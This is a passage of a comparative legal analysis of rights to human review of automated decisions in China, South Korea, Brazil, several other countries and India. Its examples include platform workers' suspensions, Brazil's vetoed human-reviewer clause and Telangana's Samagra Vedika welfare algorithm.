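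A prohibition protects even people who don't object, but it costs organisations more than a right to refuse. They must justify automation or pay someone to take part even in decisions that nobody minds being automated, such as approving a small loan in seconds.

In practice the gap is narrower than this suggests, because when a European bank relies on the GDPR's exceptions for consent or contract, the customer must ask for human intervention herself. She still has more protection than a South Korean customer, because in South Korea the same grounds remove the right to refuse, and Article 37-2 provides no other way to obtain human reprocessing.

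If a job applicant in the EU consents to automated screening and the software rejects her, she can demand that a person intervene. In China, her consent would not affect her right to refuse the decision, though the employer may do little afterwards. In South Korea, if the employer relies on her consent for the decision, she can get an explanation and a review, but the review need not involve a human. The exceptions therefore matter more in South Korea than the objection that a right to refuse leaves too much to the individual, because an applicant who knows her rights and acts on them can still fail to get a human review.

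Hong Kong's privacy law is separate from mainland China's, and a 2026 proposal there would create a qualified right, one with conditions or exceptions. South Korea's exceptions show how much of a right such limits can remove.

### A delivery worker whom an algorithm suspends

Suppose a platform's software suspends a rider's account after several late deliveries. No employee has looked at the case, and the rider cannot earn until the account reopens.

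In China, Article 24 should apply because the software assessed her behaviour and made a decision that cuts off her income. She can ask for an explanation and refuse the decision, and her contract with the platform does not prevent this. The algorithm recommendation rules give her another ground for demanding an explanation. She has a good argument that the suspension cannot stand once she refuses it, but Article 24 sets no deadline and does not require an employee to examine the late deliveries.

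In South Korea, she would first have to show that the suspension significantly affects a right. She should be able to, since the suspension stops her from using a service her contract entitles her to use. But the platform will probably argue that it made the decision on a contractual basis, which may defeat her claim. She could reply that performing the contract does not require suspension by software alone. If she loses that argument, she can still ask which criteria the software applied and submit evidence that a restaurant was slow or a road was closed. The platform could take up to 90 days to answer.

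In October 2026 China's labour ministry published a 54-article draft regulation on couriers, ride-hailing drivers, livestreamers and others (Yicai Global, *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms*, 2026). The newspaper report *外卖员、主播等权益新规* (易, 2026) sets out its rule on suspensions. Under the draft, a human must check the facts and the grounds before a company stops sending a worker orders, bans an account or demands a large sum in compensation. In a major emergency involving public safety or the public interest, the software may act alone if necessary, but a human must review the decision promptly afterwards.

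This is a prohibition with an emergency exception, so the platform has to act first. The draft also requires the platform to investigate if a worker later disputes her pay, hours, assessment or a ban, and a human must reply within 48 hours. If she is right, the platform must promptly correct the decision.

| The suspended rider | China, law in force | China, October 2026 draft | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
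| Must a human check before the suspension? | No | Yes, except in major emergencies | No |
| Can her contract defeat her claim? | No | No, if the platform manages her work | Probably, for the right to refuse |
| Must a human look at it after she objects? | Unclear | Yes | Only after a valid refusal, and the platform may restore the account instead |
| Deadline for an answer | None in Article 24 | 48 hours | 30 days, extendable to 90 |

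The draft protects workers whom a company manages even if they are not legally its employees. It excludes people who use a platform to run their own business, as 郭 explains in *让数千万人走出算法之困，新就业形态迎首部专属规章* (2026), a report in the Chinese business press. This would give platforms a reason to describe riders as independent, although the draft forbids them to push workers into registering as sole traders. Consultation closed on 8 November 2026. In CNA's *No easy gig* (2026), analysts warn that financial pressures, varied working arrangements and enforcement difficulties could limit the draft's effect.

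Small penalties are another weak point in the draft. *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026), from the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), describes a rider in Henan who accepted an order and found on arrival that the restaurant was open but not taking delivery orders. He cancelled, and the platform fined him 50 yuan. It then rejected his appeal because his evidence did not show the merchant's details. Because 50 yuan is not a large sum, the draft would probably not require a person to check the fine before it was imposed. He could dispute it and get a reply from a person within two days, but that person might reject his evidence for the same reason.

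Changing the platform's rules may help a delivery rider more than a better appeal. By 10 November 2026, 18 large Chinese platforms had signed agreements on their algorithms and working rules, covering more than 25 million workers. The newspaper commentary *当平台算法学会“商量”，奔跑者才更有尊严* (王, 2026) reports that the food-delivery services Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale have stopped deducting money for late deliveries. Riders who are repeatedly late may still have to take training or may temporarily stop receiving orders.

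Platforms are also changing when they count a delivery as late. In parts of Suzhou, a delivery app now extends the delivery window by the time a rider spends at red lights, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). Riders there get the extra time without having to refuse a decision or file an appeal.

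## Brazil's right to review, and laws that name a human reviewer

Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) lets a person ask for a review of a decision made by software. She cannot reject the decision simply because software made it, although she could in China. The version of the law that Congress passed in 2018 required a human to do the review. A provisional measure removed that requirement later that year, and Congress's attempt to restore it failed by one vote in the Senate in October 2019.

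### How Article 20 lost its human reviewer

The 2018 text gave people a right to request that decisions based solely on automated processing be reviewed "by a natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. The provisional measure, a presidential decree that has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress approves it, deleted that phrase. *Tabela Comparativa*, a side-by-side comparison of the versions by the law firm Machado Meyer, shows that the rest of the sentence stayed almost the same. According to Nazareno and Pinheiro's note for the Chamber of Deputies, the measure also dropped a duty to tell people when an organisation used their data to meet a legal obligation or carry out public policy.

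When Congress turned the measure into permanent law in 2019, it added a separate paragraph restoring the requirement that a natural person do the review. The new data-protection authority, the ANPD, had to set rules for the review that took account of an organisation's nature and size, or how much data processing it did.

President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph on 8 July 2019. He argued in Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019) that opening every solely automated decision to human review would wreck the business models of many companies, especially startups. He said it would also interfere with credit-risk analysis, which would reduce the supply of credit, affect its price, and in turn influence inflation and monetary policy. The ministries of the economy and of science, the comptroller-general and the central bank supported the veto.

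The message does not estimate these costs or mention that the paragraph gave the ANPD power to adjust the rules for small firms. It is unclear, however, whether the ANPD could have exempted a startup altogether, because under the paragraph a human "must" do the review.

Overriding a veto takes at least 257 deputies and 41 senators, according to Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019). The transcript of the session on 2 October 2019, Congresso Nacional's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2019), records 261 deputies for overriding and 163 against. Senators voted 40 to 15 to bring back the human reviewer, one vote short of the number needed. The veto survived because too few senators voted. It was after eight in the evening, many senators had gone back to their offices, and a senator asked the chair to wait for more colleagues to arrive. Several parties changed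 their recommendation while the vote was open, among them the MDB, whose leader said that citizens should have a person responsible for their complaint.

The deputies who spoke for a human reviewer mostly argued that requiring one would cost little. Celso Russomanno said that the government had been misled into expecting firms to hire thousands of people. He said that one person, perhaps the owner of a startup, could correct a wrongly typed entry. Aguinaldo Ribeiro had heard the cost objection from people in finance, and he answered that a human would step in only when someone believed that a company had misused their data.

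Both described a narrower right than the one in Article 20. The LGPD already has a separate right to correct inaccurate data. A review under Article 20 should also help a borrower whose data are accurate but whose assessment by the model is wrong, and reconsidering that assessment takes longer than correcting a typing error. Human review would therefore have cost more per case than Russomanno suggested. But there might have been few cases, if the low number of requests to South Korea's credit bureaus is any guide.

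### What the surviving right covers

Article 20 applies to solely automated decisions that affect a person's interests, expressly including those that define their personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. Unlike South Korea's right to refuse, it has no exception for consent or contract, so a borrower who agreed to automated scoring can still ask for a review.

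On request, the controller must also give clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, unless this would reveal trade secrets. If it withholds the information for that reason, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

The article sets no deadline for the review and does not say what the reviewer must examine or whether the decision stands in the meantime. It also does not require each decision to come with a notice that software made it. Data Privacy Brasil (2026), a research and advocacy organisation, raised this problem in its comments on a guide for Brazilian users of AI. The guide explained the right to review on the assumption that people would recognise an automated decision, but someone refused credit by a digital bank or turned down by a job platform often can't tell whether software made the decision.

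In June 2024 the Third Panel of the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional federal law, ruled on the case of a driver whom a ride-hailing platform had removed (Special Appeal 2.135.783). It held that the information behind the removal was the driver's personal data, and that Article 20 lets a driver demand a review of automated decisions that define his professional profile. The platform must tell the driver why it removed him and give him a chance to defend himself.

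However, the court allowed platforms to suspend a driver immediately for serious conduct and hear his defence afterwards, and it left this driver's removal in place. Even a Brazilian driver who eventually wins can therefore lose several weeks' income before anyone considers his defence. China's October 2026 draft for platform workers would require platforms to hear the worker's defence before most suspensions.

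### Whether software can review software

Whether rerunning the same model on the same data satisfies Article 20 has been in dispute since the veto. A bank could do this when a borrower asks for a review, get the same result, and tell her that it has reviewed her case.

The legislative history supports the bank on one point. Congress considered requiring a human reviewer, but the president vetoed the requirement and the veto survived a vote in Congress. A court that read the requirement back into the article would be restoring words that the veto had removed. Serpro, a state-owned technology company, reported after the vote that another machine could now do the review.

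In Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*, a civil-society coalition objected before the vote that review by another machine would make the right useless. It said the human reviewer's role was to catch discrimination and errors built into the models, and to make profiling more transparent and accountable. A second pass through the same model cannot do this, because it will repeat any bias in the first.

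The ANPD has collected arguments on both sides without choosing between them. Between November 2024 and January 2025 it asked the public 15 questions about AI and data protection, two of them largely about Article 20 and human review. Technical Note 12/2025 (ANPD, 2025) summarises the 124 contributions. Seventy contributors said they were answering for an organisation that handles personal data, so the balance of opinion in the note partly reflects the views of those who would have to pay for human reviewers. The note states that such a consultation does not represent the authority's final position.

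Opponents of compulsory human review told the ANPD that lawmakers had left it out deliberately. One contributor warned that even discussing human supervision could create an expectation with no basis in the LGPD. Others cited the cost of adding people to processes designed to run without them, and reviewers' biases, including a tendency to trust the machine. Some thought an effective automated review could be enough, and that building supervision into the system would be more efficient.

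Other contributors saw human review as essential for preventing discrimination and error. One wanted a person to review and approve every automated decision that affected someone's life, however slightly. Many wanted to limit the requirement to decisions with a large impact, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant. Furtado (2025), in *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*, adds that several contributors wanted the reviewer to be able to understand the decision and reverse it if necessary.

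According to the note, contributors agreed on the possibility of review by a qualified person but disagreed on the need for human review. Most seem to have accepted that a human ought to review serious decisions, but they disagreed about whether the law already requires it. One suggestion was for the ANPD to count a policy of human review in a company's favour when investigating it, which would encourage the practice without making it compulsory.

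On the most persuasive reading, the LGPD does not require a human reviewer, but the reviewer must consider the person's arguments. This reading lies between the two camps, and one contribution comes close to stating it. The veto removed a condition about who does the review but left the right to a review intact, and a process that cannot change the result is hard to call a review. On this reading, the bank's second run does not satisfy the LGPD because neither a person nor a system has considered what the borrower said.

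A different automated system might be able to carry out the review. In 2019 Russomanno told Congress that a computer could not correct a mistaken entry, but a language model can now read a borrower's letter, compare her payslips with the bank's file and recommend a different result. That weakens the argument that only a person can consider a point the scoring model was not built to take into account. The second system may still not be independent of the first. If the bank trained both on the same past loans, they may miss the same things, and if the second cannot overturn the first's decision, its reading of the letter makes no difference.

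A bank that refuses an applicant whenever a chatbot recommends refusal has made an automated decision. Some contributors argued that generative AI falls outside Article 20 altogether, because a model that predicts the next word does not make decisions, but they confused how a model works with how an organisation uses it.

The technical note is also relevant to the lending officer who always signs what the score indicates, a case that Article 20's wording leaves unclear. Contributors broadly agreed that a decision falls outside the article only if human participation is significant, and that merely endorsing the algorithm's result does not count. They disagreed about intermediate steps. Two wanted the right to cover an automated step that influences a later decision, much as the EU's highest court treated SCHUFA's credit scores. Others replied that intermediate steps have no effect on anyone.

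Binding rules may settle some of this. ANPD's *Parecer nº 00056/2025* (2025), a government legal opinion on planned regulations, includes Article 20 among the provisions those regulations would cover.

### The European Commission's reading

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission decided that Brazil protects personal data adequately, which lets European organisations send data there without further authorisation. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* describes the LGPD as governing automated decisions "in a way similar to" Article 22 of the GDPR. In support, it cites the LGPD's ban on using data for unlawful or abusive discrimination, the right to request a review, and the duty to provide information about the criteria. It also reads the exception for trade secrets narrowly, so a company cannot use secrecy as a blanket reason to refuse an explanation.

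Brazil's Article 20 is weaker than the comparison with Europe's Article 22 suggests, since Article 22 starts from a prohibition and often guarantees human intervention, while Article 20 does neither. Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, argues that Brazil's approach differs from Europe's because lawmakers chose to create a right to review.

The Commission requires a foreign system to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's as a whole, so the two articles could differ in their details. The decision also notes that whoever makes an automated decision using data collected in the EU will typically deal directly with the person concerned, and so fall under the GDPR anyway. A customer in Lisbon whom a Brazilian lender refuses online would then rely on Article 22. The Commission's use of the word "similar" is therefore weak evidence that Brazilian law entitles a customer in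 São Paulo to human review.

### What bill 2338/2023 would add

Brazil's main AI bill would restore human review for high-risk systems. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, analysed the text that a Senate committee approved in December 2024. People affected by a high-risk system would have a right to an explanation, a right to contest the system's output and request a review, and a right to human review of decisions. The first two rights would also cover recommendations and predictions, so a borrower could challenge a high-risk system's recommendation even if a loan officer made the final decision.

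The bill treats review and human review as separate rights. Its drafters evidently did not assume that "review" alone guarantees a human reviewer, which supports the narrower reading of Article 20.

The bill would make human review depend on the context, the risks and the state of the art in technology. The technology condition could weaken the right over time, since a company might argue that automated review has become good enough to make a human unnecessary. The company would still have to take effective and proportionate measures in every case. Trade secrets could limit the explanation it gives.

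The bill's high-risk uses include recruitment, dismissal, the management of workers and access to self-employment, so a ride-hailing driver would have a good claim to human review of an automated removal from the platform. Lending was at the centre of the 2019 veto, but a borrower's claim to review under the bill is less certain. Zanatta and Rielli's account of the high-risk list includes systems that determine access to essential public and private services, but does not name credit. A borrower would have to argue that a loan is an essential service, or wait for regulators to add credit to the list.

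The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed almost 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the Senate's record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023). A special committee there held 12 public hearings between May and September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

The Chamber then received competing proposals. Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026) describes bill 762/2026, introduced in February, which would require human review of potentially harmful automated decisions and make providers of high-impact systems liable for damage even without fault. In late May 2026, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected bill 2338/2023 to return to the Chamber's agenda alongside a government bill creating a national system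 of AI regulation. The Chamber had not yet approved bill 2338/2023. Until it does, a borrower or driver can rely only on Article 20, although separate Brazilian rules for courts and medicine require human involvement.

### Laws that name a person or require a new decision

Other countries' statutes provide for a human reviewer, a provision Brazil removed from its law, though several leave the reviewer's powers vague. The table compares only the provisions on automated decisions. General rules on answering requests may add a deadline.

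| Law | Who reviews | Trigger | Deadline | Power over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: LGPD, Article 20 | Not specified | Request, after a solely automated decision affecting the person's interests | None | "Review", not defined |
| Quebec: private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | An employee in a position to review the decision | Observations on an exclusively automated decision | None | Able to review it, with no express duty to decide again |
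| Kenya: Data Protection Act 2019, section 35 | Not named, but a new decision cannot be solely automated | Request, after a solely automated decision with legal or significant effects | "Reasonable period" | Reconsider or replace it |
| Nigeria: Data Protection Act 2023, section 37 | A human acting for the controller | Request, after a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | None | "Human intervention", not defined |
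| United Kingdom: UK GDPR, Article 22C | A human acting for the controller | Request, after a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | None | "Human intervention", not defined |
| Chile: Law 21.719, new Article 8 bis | A human must be able to intervene; reviewer not specified | Request, after an automated decision with legal or significant effects | None | Intervention and review, not defined |
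| South Africa: Protection of Personal Information Act, section 71 | Not specified | Representations about a solely automated decision based on a profile | None | Not specified |

Quebec's law is the most specific about who the reviewer must be. A business must tell a customer that a decision was exclusively automated by the time it informs her of the result. This requirement addresses the problem that Data Privacy Brasil identified. If she asks, the business must also tell her what information it used and the main factors behind the decision. She can then submit observations to a member of staff who is "in a position to review the decision", which would exclude a call-centre worker who can only read out the result.

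The section lets a customer submit observations, but it does not expressly require the employee to reconsider the case, give reasons or reply by a particular date. Ignoring the observations would defeat the purpose of the rule, though the customer would have to persuade a regulator or court that the section implies a duty to reconsider.

Kenya's law focuses on the new decision rather than the reviewer. When a controller makes a solely automated decision with legal or significant effects, it must notify the person in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. The person can then ask the controller to reconsider, or to take a new decision not based solely on automated processing. The controller must consider the request and any relevant information the person supplies, comply within a reasonable period, and tell the person in writing what it did and the outcome.

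A Kenyan borrower is better off asking for a new decision than for a reconsideration. A lender could perhaps reconsider with the same software, as the Brazilian bank did, but it must involve a person in a new decision. The borrower also gets a new result, even if it is another refusal. The new decision must not be based "solely" on automated processing, but the lender might meet that requirement by having an employee glance at the software's second answer and approve it. Kenya's section does not define how much the employee must contribute.

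Nigeria and the United Kingdom follow the European model more closely. Both entitle a person to obtain human intervention from the controller, give their side and contest a solely automated decision. Nigeria, like Kenya, gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions for contract, consent and legal authorisation. The United Kingdom now allows most such decisions and relies on the safeguards, which also include a duty to give the person information about the decision.

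British law defines when the right to human intervention arises more precisely than what the intervention must involve. The test of meaningful human involvement determines whether the original decision was solely automated, but Article 22C does not repeat that test for the person who intervenes later. It would be odd if nominal involvement were enough for a review but not enough to make the original decision count as human, so a regulator or court would have good reason to apply the same standard to both.

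Chile's Law 21.719, published in December 2024, takes effect on 1 December 2026. Its article on automated decisions helps the person affected in two ways. It covers decisions "based on" automated processing and omits the word "solely", so it may reach cases in which an officer follows a score. Its safeguards also apply in every case, even when the controller relies on consent, a contract or a statute. They include an explanation, human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to request a review. Because the article lists human intervention and review separately, a company could argue that a human need not do the review. That argument is weaker than in Brazil because a Chilean company must involve a human at some point.

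South Africa is the borderline case. Its law prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal consequences for someone or affect them substantially, if the decisions are based on a profile of matters such as creditworthiness or performance at work. One exception covers contracts. A lender may approve a loan automatically because the applicant gets what she asked for. If it refuses her automatically, it must take appropriate measures to protect her interests, including letting her make representations and telling her enough about the system's logic to do so.

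The statute does not say who must consider those representations, so a South African lender could try to have software do it, like the Brazilian bank. Simply rerunning the model would be harder to defend, because the borrower has an express right to present her case, and a model that uses only her income and repayment record cannot consider her explanation that she missed two payments while in hospital. The lender would need a person, or at least a system that could read what she wrote and change the result.

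## India's oversight duties without an individual right

Indian law does not give a rejected borrower even the right to make representations about an automated decision, which South African law provides. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 instead places duties on organisations, and most of these duties start only in May 2027. Someone harmed by a public body's software can also bring a constitutional claim, but a borrower cannot bring one against a private lender.

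### What the Act gives individuals

The Government of India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) gives individuals no right to object to automated decisions or have a person review them, although some compliance websites state that Indians have such a right. Sections 11 to 14 let an individual obtain a summary of her data and the names of those who received it, have her data corrected or erased, raise grievances, and nominate someone to act for her if she dies or loses capacity. The government's summary for citizens, Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), doesn't mention automated decisions among people's rights either. The Act defines "automated" but uses the word only to explain what counts as data and as processing.

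The closest thing to a right to refuse is the right to withdraw consent. A borrower can do this at any time, and the lender must then stop using her data within a reasonable time unless the law allows it to continue. But she bears the consequences of withdrawing. In the Act's example, a shopping app may stop taking orders from a customer who withdraws consent. A lender could likewise close her loan application. Employees have even less leverage, because an employer can use their data for employment purposes without consent.

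### Accurate data and a way to complain

Section 8(3) requires an organisation to ensure that personal data are complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use them to make a decision that affects the person they describe. This duty is broader than most of the rights in other countries because it covers decisions with even minor effects, whether a person or a program makes them.

The duty covers the data but not the judgement the bank makes from them. The bank breaches section 8(3) if its file shows a repaid loan as unpaid, but probably not if the file is correct and the model lowers the borrower's score because her income is seasonal. The government can exempt chosen organisations, including startups, from the duty, so a young lending company might not have to comply with it.

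The right to raise a grievance has the same limit. It covers an organisation's obligations under the Act, so the borrower can complain that her file is wrong, but not simply that the decision was wrong. The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, issued by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, give organisations up to 90 days to respond and do not require the response to come from a human.

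If the response does not satisfy her, she can complain to the Data Protection Board, the new regulator. The Board can impose a penalty of up to 500 million rupees for a significant breach of the accuracy duty. The money goes to the state, and the Act provides her no compensation. The Board can also issue binding directions, and it might use these to make a lender correct a file and decide again, though the Act does not mention this.

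### The duty to check algorithms

The government can designate an organisation as a "significant data fiduciary", based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of the data it handles and the risk to people's rights. Such an organisation must carry out an impact assessment and an audit every 12 months, and whoever does them must report significant findings to the Board. Under Rule 13(3), it must also use due diligence to verify that its technical measures, including algorithmic software, are not likely to pose a risk to individuals' rights. The maximum penalty for breaching these duties is 1.5 billion rupees.

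Whether Rule 13(3) covers software that makes decisions is uncertain. The rule applies to software for "hosting, display, uploading, modification, publishing, transmission, storage, updating or sharing" personal data. This list fits a social network better than a credit model, and it omits scoring and profiling. However, a regulator could argue that a lender's model modifies or updates a customer's data whenever it adds a score to her file.

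The word "rights" is also unclear. If it means only rights under the Act, a model that wrongly refuses loans may not threaten any of them, because the Act gives nobody a right against a wrong decision. A wider reading would include the constitutional rights to privacy and equality. On either reading, the organisation checks its own software, and no person has to look at an individual's case. In *DPDP Rules, 2025*, the digital-rights group SFLC.in called the requirement vital when it appeared in the draft rules, but thought that India might also need a separate AI law.

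### When the duties start

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Definitions and the provisions that set up the Board |
| November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies through which people give and withdraw consent |
| May 2027 | The accuracy duty, individual rights, grievances, algorithm checks, complaints to the Board and penalties |

In January 2026 the ministry proposed shortening the compliance timeline, and significant data fiduciaries might have had to comply by November 2026, according to Mondaq's *Compression of DPDP enforcement timeline proposed by MeitY*. The proposal does not seem to have changed the main date, since Sharma's law-firm column from later that year, *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*, still gives 13 May 2027. In October, India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026)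 reported an order on audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities.

The Board exists in law but had no chairperson or members in mid-November 2026. The ministry had invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May, but an official told Hindustan Times that it had not settled the appointments by 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Courts were nonetheless already referring litigants to the Board (Chaudhary, *India's Data Protection Board*, 2026). The Act also bars civil courts from hearing matters within the Board's powers, so a complainant could have nowhere to take a case while the Board is empty.

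### The AI Governance Guidelines

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025, written by a ministry-appointed committee, come closer to asking for human oversight. Under their "People First" principle, humans should "as far as possible, have final control over AI systems". They also recommend human-in-the-loop mechanisms "where appropriate" at critical decision points, so that a person can review or override an output before it causes harm. For high-speed share trading, where a person would be too slow, they suggest automated checks and circuit breakers.

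This advice is about designing systems, mainly so as to keep control of them. It would favour having an officer check a loan refusal before the bank sends it, but it does not let the borrower demand that check. The recommendation on grievances would help the borrower more. Under it, organisations should offer a visible complaints channel in several languages, answer within a reasonable time, and use what they learn to improve the product.

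None of this is binding. The committee concluded that India does not need a separate AI law for now because existing laws can deal with many of the risks, and it preferred voluntary measures that regulators might later make compulsory. Its principles include "Innovation over Restraint", which gives responsible innovation priority over caution when all else is equal. But the committee accepted that India might introduce additional rights if existing rules could not handle emerging risks to individuals.

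### Banks, lenders and the securities market

The guidelines leave enforcement to each industry's regulator. In finance, the main regulators are the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). The guidelines adapted their seven principles from an August 2025 report by a Reserve Bank committee on a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI, known as FREE-AI. That report, also only a recommendation, called for a "tolerant" stance towards a financial firm's first or one-off AI error. This may make firms more willing to try new tools, but a borrower denied a loan because of the error still needs someone to correct it.

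The Reserve Bank's digital-lending rules of 2025 bind banks and other regulated lenders. Lenders must provide a contact for complaints, and a borrower whose complaint remains unresolved after 30 days can take it to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman. The rules do not entitle a borrower to have a person decide her application.

| Instrument | Force | What it offers a person whom software has refused |
|---|---|---|
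| Data protection Act and Rules | Binding, main duties from May 2027 | Accurate data and a grievance procedure |
| AI Governance Guidelines | Recommendation | Human control where possible; a complaints channel |
| FREE-AI report | Recommendation to the Reserve Bank | Principles for lenders to follow |
| Reserve Bank digital-lending rules | Binding on regulated lenders | A complaints officer, then an ombudsman |
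| SEBI's 2025 amendment on AI tools | Binding on regulated firms | A firm that must answer for its tools |
| SEBI's June 2025 guidelines on AI | Issued as a draft for consultation | Proposed oversight and testing by firms |

### The constitutional route

A person dealing with a public body has older protections. Natural justice requires an authority to hear a person before deciding against her, and to do so without bias. Article 14 of the constitution guarantees equality before the law, and the Supreme Court has long treated arbitrary state action as a breach of it. In *Maneka Gandhi v Union of India* (1978), which concerned a journalist whose passport the government had impounded without giving reasons, the Court held that a procedure depriving someone of personal liberty must be fair and not arbitrary.

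By this argument, the state must give a poor family a hearing before it relies on welfare software to cancel their ration card, because the card legally entitles them to cheap food. The state must tell the family why it intends to cancel the card, for example because its records list them as car owners. It must then give them a chance to reply, and an official must consider the reply before the card is cancelled. If the official can't explain the software's conclusion, the family can't respond to it and the hearing serves no purpose. Article 14 also bars the state from treating two equally poor families differently because one of them shares a name with a car owner.

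This route avoids the main weakness of laws on solely automated decisions, because the family does not have to prove that software acted alone. However, it applies to the state but generally not to private companies. A family applying for a first card usually has a weaker claim to a hearing than one losing an existing card. The family needs a lawyer, and a court that finds the procedure unfair will often send the case back to the same department.

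### Samagra Vedika

The company Posidex built Telangana's Samagra Vedika system in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, to compile profiles of people of interest. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, found that the state tried the system on food cards the same year and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018.

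The system searches up to 30 government databases for records that seem to belong to the same person. Because names and addresses vary between databases, it uses machine learning to judge whether two records match. It then looks for anything that would disqualify the family, such as a four-wheeled vehicle, a regular job or a shop. If it finds a close enough match, it marks the claimant as ineligible.

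Officials formally made the decisions. They still had to verify claims physically and, before deciding, check the software's result. They could accept the result, or reject it with reasons and evidence. Agreeing with the software therefore took less work than disagreeing.

The system confused Bismillah Bee's husband, Syed Ali, who pulled a rickshaw, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. The authorities had cancelled the family's card in 2016, and in 2021 they rejected her application to renew it because of the car. She traced the car's real owner with help from a non-profit. Officials accepted that the algorithm had made a mistake, but then refused her again, saying that her family earned too much. The investigation found that this was untrue. She said that nobody had visited her home.

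Nobody has published a reliable count of the families the system wrongly excluded. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice, but that period began two years before the system was in use. The Supreme Court's order refers to 1.9 million cancelled cards, while Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* gives 2.1 million. Many of those families may have been ineligible.

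### What the courts ordered

The activist S.Q. Masood challenged the cancellations in the public interest, complaining that the state had given cardholders no hearing. Telangana's High Court dismissed the case because the COVID-19 lockdown had ended. On appeal, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), two judges of the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to verify all the cancelled cards in the field and to consider cardholders' representations without undue delay. They also told the state's most senior civil servant to explain what field checks officials had made before the cancellations.

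*You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that the bench told the state at the hearing, "You cannot cancel before verification". That is close to a rule of prior approval, but it was an oral remark. The written order does not mention natural justice or Article 14, or set out what a state must do before relying on an algorithm. A lawyer in another state can use the order as an example of a remedy but will have to find the legal principle in older cases.

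By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for verification and processed 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5 per cent. The investigation treats this as a minimum error rate and contrasts it with the government's claim that the system linked people to the wrong vehicle or house in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. The two figures measure different things, and families who applied for a recheck were not a random sample. People with a good case were more likely to apply, which would make 7.5 per cent too high for all cancelled cards. But some wrongly excluded families would not have heard about the recheck, and officials may have rejected good claims again, as they did Bee's. It is safest to conclude only that human rechecking restored the claims of more than 15,000 families whom the state had turned away.

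The Court had ordered field verification of all 1.9 million cards, but the applications amount to only about a quarter of that number. If the state checked only the families who applied, it made people request a review that it had a duty to carry out without being asked.

Individual lawsuits brought slower relief. Bee and at least four other women went to the High Court, which found two of them eligible in November 2023, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. The two still had to wait for the state to issue new cards. One of them, Maher Bee, had applied in 2018 and been turned down over a car her family did not own. In January 2024, South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* reported that the state was using the same system to process the new applications.

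### Whether the new Act would have helped

A false match is an error in personal data, so Telangana would have breached a duty to ensure accuracy if section 8(3) had been in force. The Rules require only "reasonable efforts" at accuracy when the state uses data to provide benefits. Because rules made under the Act must be consistent with it, Bee could argue that the stricter wording of section 8(3) prevails.

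A person's right to correct the data the state uses about her is less secure. Section 12 covers data she has consented to have used, but the state may, without her consent, use databases approved by the central government. Section 17(4) seems to assume that people can correct data the state uses to make decisions about them, so a court would have to reconcile the two provisions. The Rules would at least require the state to tell her that it was using her data and give her a contact for questions.

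### The case for India's approach

Supporters of light rules point first to speed. Yash Shah, who runs a software company, told the broadcaster DW that a startup in Bengaluru could introduce an AI model for assessing loans faster under India's voluntary safeguards than under Europe's mandatory ones. People whom banks have ignored may then get credit sooner if the model is good, but a bad model can also reach more people before anyone has tested it.

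Telangana's officials argue that human discretion was the original problem. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that in-person verification had been opaque and had led to corruption. This is a serious point, since an official who can restore a card can also demand a bribe for it. It would be more convincing if outsiders could examine the software that replaced in-person verification. The state refused to release the source code, citing the company's rights, and Amnesty International (2024) had to abandon an audit because it could not get access.

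The best argument for India's approach is that duties can protect people who never complain. A right to review a solely automated decision might not have helped Bee, because an official had formally made the decision. India's accuracy duty applies even when an official makes the decision, and a state that took it seriously would have looked for false matches before cancelling anything.

That argument depends on someone enforcing the duty, which nobody in India can yet do. It also fails when accurate data lead to a wrong judgement. David Nolan of Amnesty argued in the organisation's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) that people affected by these systems have "little to no access to remedy". For welfare claimants this is slightly too strong, since the Supreme Court ordered a recheck that benefited thousands of families. But the recheck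 required a public-interest lawsuit and came years after the first cancellations.

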